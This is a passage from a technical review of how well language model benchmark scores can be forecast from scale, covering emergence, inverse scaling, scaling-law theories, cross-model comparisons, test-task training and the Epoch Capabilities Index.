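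The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by its worst token's loss, a continuous measure that requires every token to be good. Success did become possible suddenly, when the models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer (attention heads pass information between tokens). But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

To test larger models with less compute, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they did not give a valid option. With 10% MMLU, some still failed this way, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing.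 Above 20% MMLU, all 80 scored at least 25%. The larger model did so consistently with 10% MMLU.

Much of this jump therefore came from learning the answer format, which Bhagia and colleagues also found to be hard for small models. Resetting two layers only approximates retraining the whole model, and it may exaggerate or understate the variation between full runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses complete runs instead, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In these runs too, some abilities appeared suddenly and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task needs. This is consistent with theories that models learn discrete skills one at a time.

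In such cases, a useful forecast would give the probability that a run succeeds and its likely score if it does. Estimating both takes many runs at each model size, and nobody has done this for the largest models.

### Scores that fall and then recover

Random variation between runs can also make average scores fall as models get larger. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that the average got worse over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

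Other declines are systematic. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest whose results Ian McKenzie and colleagues published in 2023, rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organisers chose 11 winning tasks and gave four explanations for the declines:

- Larger models have stronger memories of familiar text. Asked to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with an unusual word, they are more likely to write "fonder" anyway.
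- Larger models imitate human mistakes more closely, including common errors in logic.
- Some tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. When a question includes "not", a model may answer the question as if that word were missing.
- Solved examples in the prompt can be correct but misleading. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was wise. In every example the wise bets win and the foolish ones lose, so the model may learn to judge by the outcome.

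Several of these declines soon reversed. Jason Wei and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on PaLM models trained with up to five times the compute of the largest models in the contest. Only four tasks still got worse with scale. Six had U-shaped curves, with scores falling and then recovering, and scores on the remaining task rose throughout. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had also reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, getting nearly every question right.

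Wei and colleagues suggest that the U-shape occurs because medium-sized models are good enough to do the distracting task, while the largest can recognise it as a distraction and do the real one. If so, a falling score is weak evidence of further decline, but a forecaster cannot tell from this how much larger a model must be before the score recovers.

The effect of a training method can also reverse with scale. The 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues reports that one method of fine-tuning models to follow written instructions lowered scores for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them for models of around 100 billion. A developer who had tried it only on small models would have abandoned it. Other researchers later got the method to work in smaller models of a different design, so the size at which it starts to help is not fixed either.

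### Curves with breaks

A sigmoid cannot describe a score that falls and then rises, or one that changes speed twice. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022):

y = a + b x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))^(−c1 f1) × … × (1 + (x/dn)^(1/fn))^(−cn fn)

Here y is the error or another measure of performance, x is compute, parameters or data, and a is the limit that y approaches. Without the bracketed factors, this is an ordinary power law with a floor. Each factor adds a "break", where the curve changes from one power law to another. The constant d sets where the break occurs, c sets how much the slope changes, and f sets how gradual the change is.

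When a curve has one break, its slope is c0 well before the break and c0 + c1 well after it. If c0 is 0.02 and c1 is 0.5, ten times more compute cuts the reducible error by less than 5% before the break and by 70% after it, which looks like emergence on a graph. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some jumps may be real breaks of this kind and that others may come from the scoring rule.

In a comment on Finnveden's 2023 post, Caballero said that sigmoids do not extrapolate performance accurately and recommended the broken law instead. Finnveden took this to mean, roughly, that a forecaster should find the most recent break and extend the power law that follows it. But the test scores were too noisy to extrapolate from only the last few points. A practical compromise might be to fit a power law only to scores above about 50%. That would make sense if the speed at which models rise above chance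 does little to predict how quickly they approach a perfect score, which Finnveden thought plausible.

Noise is a bigger problem when a law has many constants. A law with one break has six constants, and the GPT-3 data have only eight model sizes. Finnveden's sigmoids needed two, the position and the steepness. More flexibility also does not help with a break beyond the largest model tested, because flat scores contain no information about where they will start to rise.

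## Theories of why loss predicts some tasks and not others

A theory that identified which abilities a model learns next as its loss falls could help where curves fitted to small models fail. Several theories reproduce the smooth loss curve, but they make few predictions about particular tasks.

### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that predicting text breaks down into a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call "quanta". Examples are continuing a number sequence or recalling a fact. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most often used skills first because they lower the loss most. They also assume that use follows a power law, so the chance that a random token calls for the k-th skill is

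p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose the loss is b on tokens whose skill the model lacks and a on tokens whose skill it has. After n skills, the average loss is

loss = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) from n onward, which is proportional to n^−α. The loss above the floor a therefore falls as n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, so the loss above the floor follows a power law in model size.

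The steps don't show in the average loss because each one is tiny. The n-th skill removes about α/n of the remaining reducible loss. With α = 0.34, Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for model size, the 1,000th skill removes about 0.03% of it. But on the few tokens that need that skill, the loss drops from b to a at once. Scores on a test that depends on one skill, or on several close together in the order, should therefore jump. Scores should improve gradually on a test whose skills are far apart, and so should an average over many tests.

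Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text, though they made no such forecast for a specific skill. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, a skill used a tenth as often needs ten times as much text. With α = 0.34, it also sits 5.6 times as far down the list of skills ranked by use, so it needs 5.6 times as many parameters and about 56 times as much compute.

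They first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which come up far more often than others. In each subtask, the network must determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contains an odd or even number of ones. As small networks got more parameters or data, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. So the mechanism works on data built to have the structure the theory assumes.

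The evidence from language is weaker. The researchers measured the loss of Pythia models, a public series with up to several billion parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens but fell at several sizes on most, which they attribute to several skills helping to predict the same token. With enough skills per token, the theory can fit any smooth curve, so gradual improvement does not test it. They also had only one run per size, and acknowledge that some sharp drops could be noise.

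A stricter test is whether skill frequencies fall with rank at the predicted rate. The average loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.08. The researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters training on each token would change, and the group sizes fell at a slope of −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and count this as agreement. But α is the size of the slope minus one, so the measurement is consistent with any α from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size and Hoffmann and colleagues', which is more than four times larger.

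If each skill needs a fixed number of examples, the theory also predicts that the exponent for text is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for size. The table compares this prediction with the published scaling laws.

| Scaling law | Exponent for size | Predicted exponent for text | Fitted exponent for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
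| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

Only the middle row comes close to the theory's prediction. In the other two, the exponent for text is larger than the one for size, which the theory rules out. One likely reason is that the theory treats parameters and text as separate limits, although larger networks learn more from each token. Michaud and colleagues list this among the theory's weaknesses, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

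*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* offers more direct evidence that some abilities are discrete. Copying attention patterns from a model saved just after an ability appeared into one saved just before gave the earlier model most of the ability. But frequency alone did not decide what a network learned. In an artificial task with 32-bit inputs, small networks learned patterns that depended on very few bits or on nearly all of them, and failed on those in between. A forecaster would therefore need to know how hard a skill is to learn as well as how often it is needed in text. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the quantization model and suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, which would make even single skills appear less suddenly.

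### A rival explanation of the loss curve

A power law could also arise without discrete skills, from overlap between a model's internal representations. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, using at most a few thousand numbers per token. It can do this only if the representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. When many directions share a space of m dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. These overlaps cause errors, so the loss from this source falls as 1/m, and doubling the model's width m halves it.

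In their small artificial networks, this held for a wide range of feature frequencies. When they instead made the networks keep only the most common features, the loss depended on these frequencies, much as in the quantization model.

They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps in the output layer shrank roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on width fell as m^−0.91. From DeepMind's results they calculated an exponent of 0.88. Both exponents are near the predicted value of 1. This account fits more closely than the quantization model does, and over a wider range of models. But it covers only how models represent tokens, not the processing in the layers between input and output, which the researchers expect to matter more above 70 billion parameters.

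If superposition produces the power law, the shape of the loss curve isn't evidence for discrete skills. The superposition theory also doesn't help a forecaster choose between tasks, because Liu, Liu and Gore make no predictions about tasks. They only note that models with the same loss may differ in reasoning or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

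The quantization model treats skills as independent, but most useful tasks combine them. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) model text as short pieces, each of which takes several randomly drawn skills to understand. They assume that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a piece, and that its loss on those questions closely tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text. A model with low reducible loss therefore makes mistakes on only a few pieces. Because the skills in each piece are random, only a few skills can have a high error rate, so the model must be good at most skills.

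The same argument applies to combinations of skills if the pieces are joined in twos, since each joined piece contains random pairs of skills. A joined piece counts as wrong if either half is wrong, which at most doubles the error rate. Halving the reducible loss brings the error rate back to its old level, so the better model can handle most pairs of skills at least as well as the old one handled single skills. With a quarter of the original reducible loss, a model can do the same for groups of four.

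Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents imply that using ten times more parameters and ten times more text, which takes a hundred times more compute, roughly halves the reducible loss. The number of skills a model can combine should therefore at least double with each hundredfold increase in compute. After at most a millionfold increase, a model should be as competent with groups of eight skills as it previously was with single skills. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10^32 groups of eight, far more than any training text could contain, so the model would have to handle most of them without having seen those skills together.

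For a forecaster, this means that models should learn a task combining familiar skills at a roughly predictable point after they learn the skills themselves, even if the combination is new. But the result covers most combinations without identifying which, so any particular task could be an exception. Arora and Goyal also say they can't predict how fast the loss will fall within a domain such as mathematics or coding.

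Arora and Goyal then helped to build a test based on the theory, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). It draws several skills, such as metaphor or a type of logical argument, at random from a list of 101 and asks a chatbot to illustrate them all in a few sentences on a given topic. The table shows the percentage of skill combinations for which GPT-4 gave full marks to the best of three attempts.

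| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |

Stronger models can usually combine more skills, which broadly fits the theory. Yu and colleagues also estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used a combination of skills and topic that was absent from its training text. The doubling rule remains untested because there are no single-skill scores to compare with. The Llama models also share their training text, so by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters cuts the reducible loss by only about 30%.

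Scores depended heavily on the grader. Llama 2 70B's two-skill score was 90% instead of 28% when it graded its own answers. Post-training also makes scores harder to compare, because preliminary results suggested that fine-tuning on examples of the test raises them.

The theory also implies that models master common skills sooner. Under stricter grading, removing the 17 most common skills from the test lowered GPT-4's score on tasks requiring five skills from 24% to 12%, but slightly raised its scores on tasks requiring two to four.

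### The order in which tasks arrive

If every model learned skills in the same order, a forecaster could make some use of these theories without measuring any frequencies. Liu, Sun and colleagues looked for such an order in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), using 91 simple tasks and models from four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when in training each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81. Models learned to copy first, then to make simple changes such as putting a word in capitals, then to change grammatical form, and later to translate.

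Some of the tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", chain simpler ones together. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts, as one would expect if they build complex skills from simple ones. In 19 cases they learned it before one of its parts, and in 3 they learned it before both.

Of the work covered here, this comes closest to predicting which specific tasks a model will learn next. If a new model follows the usual order, a developer who knows which tasks it has mastered can guess which come next. But the order is only a tendency across many tasks. Differences between random seeds can still cause a model to learn a particular ability early, late or not at all. The agreement between models also dropped substantially when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

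Liu, Sun and colleagues predicted the learning curves of combined tasks without using the scores on those tasks. They relied instead on the curves of other tasks that the model represents internally in a similar way. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. However, finding a task's internal representation required prompts that the model already answered correctly, so the method can reconstruct how a trained model learned a task but can't predict the first appearance of an ability in a model that doesn't exist yet. None of the theories has correctly predicted a specific task that a larger, still untrained model would learn.

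### Equal loss, different ability

All these accounts treat the loss as a measure of what a model has learned. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) show in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that the loss can fail to measure this. They generated text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly, and trained networks until their loss almost reached it. Unlike GPT models, the networks predicted missing words from the text on both sides.

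Accuracy on other tasks kept rising after the loss stopped falling. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones at nearly the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9% on three kinds of text. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to be bad at other tasks while keeping its loss low. They compared it with a normal network and with a hypothetical "lookup table", which represents each sentence only by the exact probabilities of the missing words.

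| Model | Loss (floor 3.196) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible loss but the worst accuracy. Loss depends only on a model's output probabilities, and models with very different internal workings can produce the same probabilities. Accuracy on these tasks depended on the internal workings, because the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's representations.

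They argue that normal training does better because it favours "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Random noise keeps moving the parameters after the loss has settled and tends to push them toward flatter solutions. A larger network has more solutions, including flatter ones. In their experiments, flatter solutions tended to be more accurate, but their proof that the flattest solution is more useful covers only an artificial language of matching brackets.

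Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that models with equal loss did about equally well on twelve tests. The two results are compatible because Du and colleagues prompted their models directly, while the other study fine-tuned its models. A prompted model's score depends only on its output probabilities. Models with the same average loss could still have different probabilities on the test questions, but Du and colleagues' models shared their data, tokeniser and basic design, which probably kept such differences small. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on a model's internal workings, so it may differ between two models with the same loss.

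Liu, Xie and colleagues show that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but not how large the difference is in practice. Their networks had at most 730 million parameters, and their experiments included deliberate sabotage, which no developer would do. They also cite earlier work in which larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones with similar perplexity, so the difference is not limited to fine-tuning.

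### Small gains near the floor

Even where loss and ability move together, a tiny fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Arora and Goyal explain this with a well-known test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on the question of who feared violence, and all of it is reducible. If one token in 1,000 depends on a pronoun like this, learning to resolve all such pronouns would lower the average loss by only 0.0007 but raise the score on a two-option pronoun test from 50% to 100%.

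Measurements on real text fit this picture. Michaud and colleagues found that the Pythia models' most common loss on a single token was close to zero. Most of the average loss came from tokens that the models had given a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. Many of those tokens are probably unpredictable, so the average is a poor measure of how well the models predict the tokens where skill makes a difference.

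The quantization model implies that the effect grows as the loss nears its floor, because the skills still to be learned are rarer and each one lowers the average loss less. With α = 0.34, halving the reducible loss requires 7.7 times as many skills. Halving it again lowers the loss by only half as much, yet adds 7.7 times as many new skills as the first halving did. But rare skills are not necessarily valuable, and many of the new ones could be obscure facts.

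Checking the argument requires knowing how close a model's loss is to the floor. The table shows what a fall in total loss from 1.80 to 1.75 would mean for three possible floors. The last column applies Arora and Goyal's rule that a model can combine more skills as its reducible loss shrinks.

| Floor | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Cut in reducible loss | Growth in skills combined |
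|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 1.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1.74 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 83% | 6 times |

The same measured improvement in loss could be modest or enormous, depending on the floor. Arora and Goyal point out that nobody can calculate the floor from the text alone, because that would require knowing how predictable people's writing is. Two estimates of the floor fitted to DeepMind's data, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by more than the entire reducible loss in two of the three rows. Anyone can reconcile a small fall in loss with a large gain on tests by picking a floor that makes them agree, so the argument will be hard to refute until someone finds an independent way to measure the floor of real text.

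## Comparisons across published models

Researchers who can't afford to train a series of models of different sizes can still study scaling by comparing published models, because developers report test scores and often the number of parameters and training tokens. But a newer model that beats an older one has usually been trained with more compute, on better data, and on more examples of the kind of question on the test, so its score doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

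### One curve for many developers

For Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen collected MMLU and BIG-Bench results for models of 36 sizes and 11 designs, covering a 100,000-fold range of compute. The models were trained on very different amounts of text per parameter, so Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and data. He then converted the loss into "scaled compute", the compute that a model with well-balanced size and training data would need to reach it. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, GPT-3's scaled compute is about a third of the compute it used, because it was trained on too little text for its size.

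Owen fitted an S-curve to predict score from scaled compute. He tested it by leaving out the models with the most scaled compute, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the scores of the models he had left out. For models with ten times more scaled compute than those used in the fit, the predictions missed aggregate scores by 6 percentage points on average. For single BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points in the 2024 version of the paper. Predictions were within 10% on more than half of these tasks, but the errors were much larger on some, particularly multiple-choice tasks.

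Averaging reduces only the errors that tasks do not share. BIG-Bench Hard, one of the aggregates, combines 23 difficult tasks. If each task had an independent error of about 18 points, their average would have an error of just under 4 points (18 divided by the square root of 23). The measured error was 6, which suggests that the tasks share some of their error. A shared error of about 5 points and a separate error of about 17 points per task would roughly produce both the 18 and the 6. Adding more tasks would reduce the contribution of the separate errors but not the shared error, which could come from anything that raises or lowers a model's scores on all tasks, such as unusually good training data.

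The method, like most forecasts from small training runs, needs a test on which models have already begun to improve. In 2023 Epoch AI extrapolated that models would pass the human level of 80% on BIG-Bench at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90% chance that they would pass it by 5 × 10^26. So even for an aggregate benchmark, the compute needed to reach that score was uncertain by close to a factor of ten.

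### Shared abilities and unequal efficiency

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) deal with the differences between developers by assuming that all models draw on the same few underlying abilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. A family is a set of models, such as Llama 2, that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes.

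They started with the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models, followed by further combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first combination, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second, which emphasises mathematics and code, and a third, which mainly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%.

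Within each family, these abilities rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

S is the set of abilities, C is training compute, and θ_f and ν_f are the slope and starting level for family f. To forecast a harder task, the researchers fitted one S-curve to all the families together:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

The weights β measure how much each ability matters for the task. The researchers then restated each model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. A model trained with 3 × 10^22 FLOP that performs as well as a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23 FLOP has a value of 10^23 FLOP on this scale.

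The researchers tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the two non-arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. Many of these small models were already near perfect at arithmetic, so for the arithmetic tasks the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter of that level to keep the forecasts from being trivial. The scores followed smooth S-curves, and the forecasts were far more accurate than ones based on compute alone. The same steep curves could have looked like jumps if the researchers had tested only five models spread over a wide range of compute.

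Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's scores from clearly weaker models on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to act over many steps, and found that programming ability contributed heavily to these predictions. This test was more limited, because only GPT-4 and Claude 2 were held out on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other.

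In another experiment they predicted how much reasoning step by step before answering would improve stronger models' scores on GSM8K. The gain grew markedly with ability. Sampling five such answers and taking the most common one gave a further gain, which grew much less with ability.

The method predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others, which nobody has before the model exists. Someone forecasting GPT-N would have to estimate those scores from the family's slope and starting level, which are known only once the developer has released several models trained in the same way. The method is better suited to predicting how an existing model will do on an expensive new test.

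### Practice for the test

A model family can also look efficient because its developer prepared it for the tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating. A developer may add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text, or choose the data mixture that gives the best test results, without using the test questions.

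"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With compute held equal, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than earlier ones and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. This reduced the gap to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero, because the fine-tuning improved older models a great deal and newer ones only a little.

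Leaked questions could also have produced the original gap, so the researchers changed the format of other tests. The table shows the newer models' advantage, in percentage points, when models are scored on the probability they give to each full answer and when they have to answer with a letter.

| Test | Full answers | Letters | Letters, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
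| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The newer models were better almost only when they had to pick a letter. This suggests that they had practised the format, because memorising the questions should have given them some advantage in both formats. GPT-4 also got its high ARC-Challenge score in the letter format.

The adjustment may remove some real progress. A newer model that saw more mathematics in pretraining really is better at mathematics, and fine-tuning an older model on 200 million tokens of mathematics gives it the practice it lacked. The gain is useful to anyone who needs mathematics done, but it is a poor basis for extrapolation because a developer can add the missing practice only once.

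Snell and colleagues found that practice also lowers the compute at which scores start to rise. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to improve on MMLU at about 10^22 FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. A forecaster who mixes models with and without practice will see extra scatter and may place the start of the rise at too much compute.

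### Skills that respond differently to size and text

Ruan and colleagues let every family have its own slope for each ability, which takes many constants to estimate from a few models per family. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, say that this leads to poor predictions. In their version, families differ in their starting level for each skill but share the same slopes:

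skill = family level + β1 log N + β2 log D + β3 (log N)(log D)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An S-curve that starts at the score expected from guessing then turns a weighted sum of skills into a test score. Four skills were enough to fit 285 models and 12 tests, with the post-trained version of a family treated as a separate family. Each skill was tied to one test to give it a meaning.

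| Skill | Anchor test | Effect of size (β1) | Effect of text (β2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH Level 5 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language | BIG-Bench Hard | 0.66 | 0.45 |

More text improves mathematics scores more than a larger network does, while the reverse is true for common sense. Two models with equal compute can therefore have different strengths, and a forecast from compute alone will be too high on some tests and too low on others. The fit is a guide only to the direction of this effect, not its size, because the compute allocations it produces are extreme. For 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the optimum is 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. Both are at the edge of the range the researchers allowed.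 The usual 20 tokens per parameter would give a model of about 23 billion parameters.

Cai and colleagues also give each forecast a range meant to contain the true score 95% of the time. They withheld larger models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B, kept smaller members of the same families in the data, and found that nearly all the measured scores fell inside the ranges. Most ranges were narrow, but they were wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Most of that width came from scatter among similar models, so fitting the same formula to more models would not have narrowed those ranges much.

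### What a given amount of compute can buy

A developer may want to know how high a score they can reach with a given pretraining budget and good current post-training, rather than how the average model scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) study this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing results and their own tests of about 2,400 models.

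For each test, they estimate the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. The highest score would be a worse guide because it may be a fluke. They fit an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, penalising a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so that only about 2% of models lie above the curve. The table gives the curve's height at 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's compute, and shows whether a curve fitted to one period still matched the next.

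| Test | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | some early rise |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56.3% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | rising |
| MuSR | 53.5% | stable |
| GPQA | 42.4% | stable |

"Stable" means that the share of newer models under the curve was within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is a mild test, because at 96% twice as many models as intended would be above the curve. A flat ceiling that ignores compute had an average error of 3.6 points, against 2.2 for the S-curve. The later periods were only three months long, and the check covered only amounts of compute already present in the earlier period, so it did not test extrapolation to larger models. The newly tested models, released up to March 2026, provide better evidence. Except in mathematics, the best of them mostly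 still fell below the old curves.

Zhang and colleagues separately estimated that the highest score attainable by a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the whole period, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on about 13 trillion tokens uses 10^24 FLOP. The 53.9% in the table pools all the periods, so it is probably well below what a developer could get from the same compute by the end of the period.

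Post-training explains part of the difference. Models with only pretraining were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Leaked questions could also have raised the mathematics scores. To check, the researchers compared 90 leading models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with their scores on an older mathematics test. Models released after the competition, which could have been trained on its questions, did slightly better than their older test scores predicted, but the difference could easily have been chance. This rules out a large effect from leaks of AIME 2025, but not a modest one. The comparison also can't detect leaks of the older test, because any of the models could have been trained on it.

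### One scale for many tests

A curve for a single test stops being useful when the test saturates, which now often happens within months or a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many tests into one scale, and Epoch AI uses their method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula gives each model one number and each test two:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

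C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. A program fits all these values together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the published ones. The fit doesn't use compute or release dates, so any trend in ability against either one comes from the scores.

The original study had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The missing scores are not a problem as long as enough models have scores on both older and newer tests. In this invented example, both tests have a steepness of 2 and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

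| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 1 |
| C | not taken | 50% | 2 |
| D | not taken | 88% | 3 |

B scored 88% on the old test, which implies an ability of 1. Given that ability, its 12% on the new test implies that the new test has a difficulty of 2. C and D can then be placed on the same scale as A, although they share no test with it. On the old test, C would score 98.2% and D 99.8%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. On the new test, their scores differ by 38 points.

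The example also shows how one misleading score can distort other models' ratings. Suppose B had been trained specifically for the new test and scored 20%. The new test would then look easier than it is, and the ratings of C and D would both fall by 0.3. Real fits have many linking models, which limits the error from any one of them, but the errors would not cancel out if many developers trained their models for the test.

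Developers may publish only the results that make a model look good. To counter this, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores. It requires at least four test results for each model. It also warns that developers can tune models to popular tests, and that makers of open models may do so more aggressively. In that case, closed models are further ahead than their scores suggest.

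On the public ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and a model's score can shift when new results for other models arrive. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability had risen by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or roughly 15 ECI points. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points in September 2026, about 13 months after GPT-5's release. This is 16 points more than GPT-5, so the pace over that period was close to the earlier trend.

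A steady trend does not guarantee a good forecast. A line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because models trained to reason at length arrived just afterwards. Ho and colleagues also found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, but their method is prone to false positives. It detected an acceleration 38% of the time in artificial data that had none.

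One number cannot describe everything a model does. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a test of fixing real software and lower on a test involving images, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so they have no single level of difficulty, and extends the index to four skills. The fit also tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models do well on them at first and most scores therefore lie on the flat part of the curve.

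A high ECI score also doesn't show that a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 trial in which it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on the ECI. That month Epoch AI also moved the index to a new statistical model with better-founded estimates of uncertainty, so that readers can judge whether a small gap between two models reflects a real difference.

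### Better methods at the same compute

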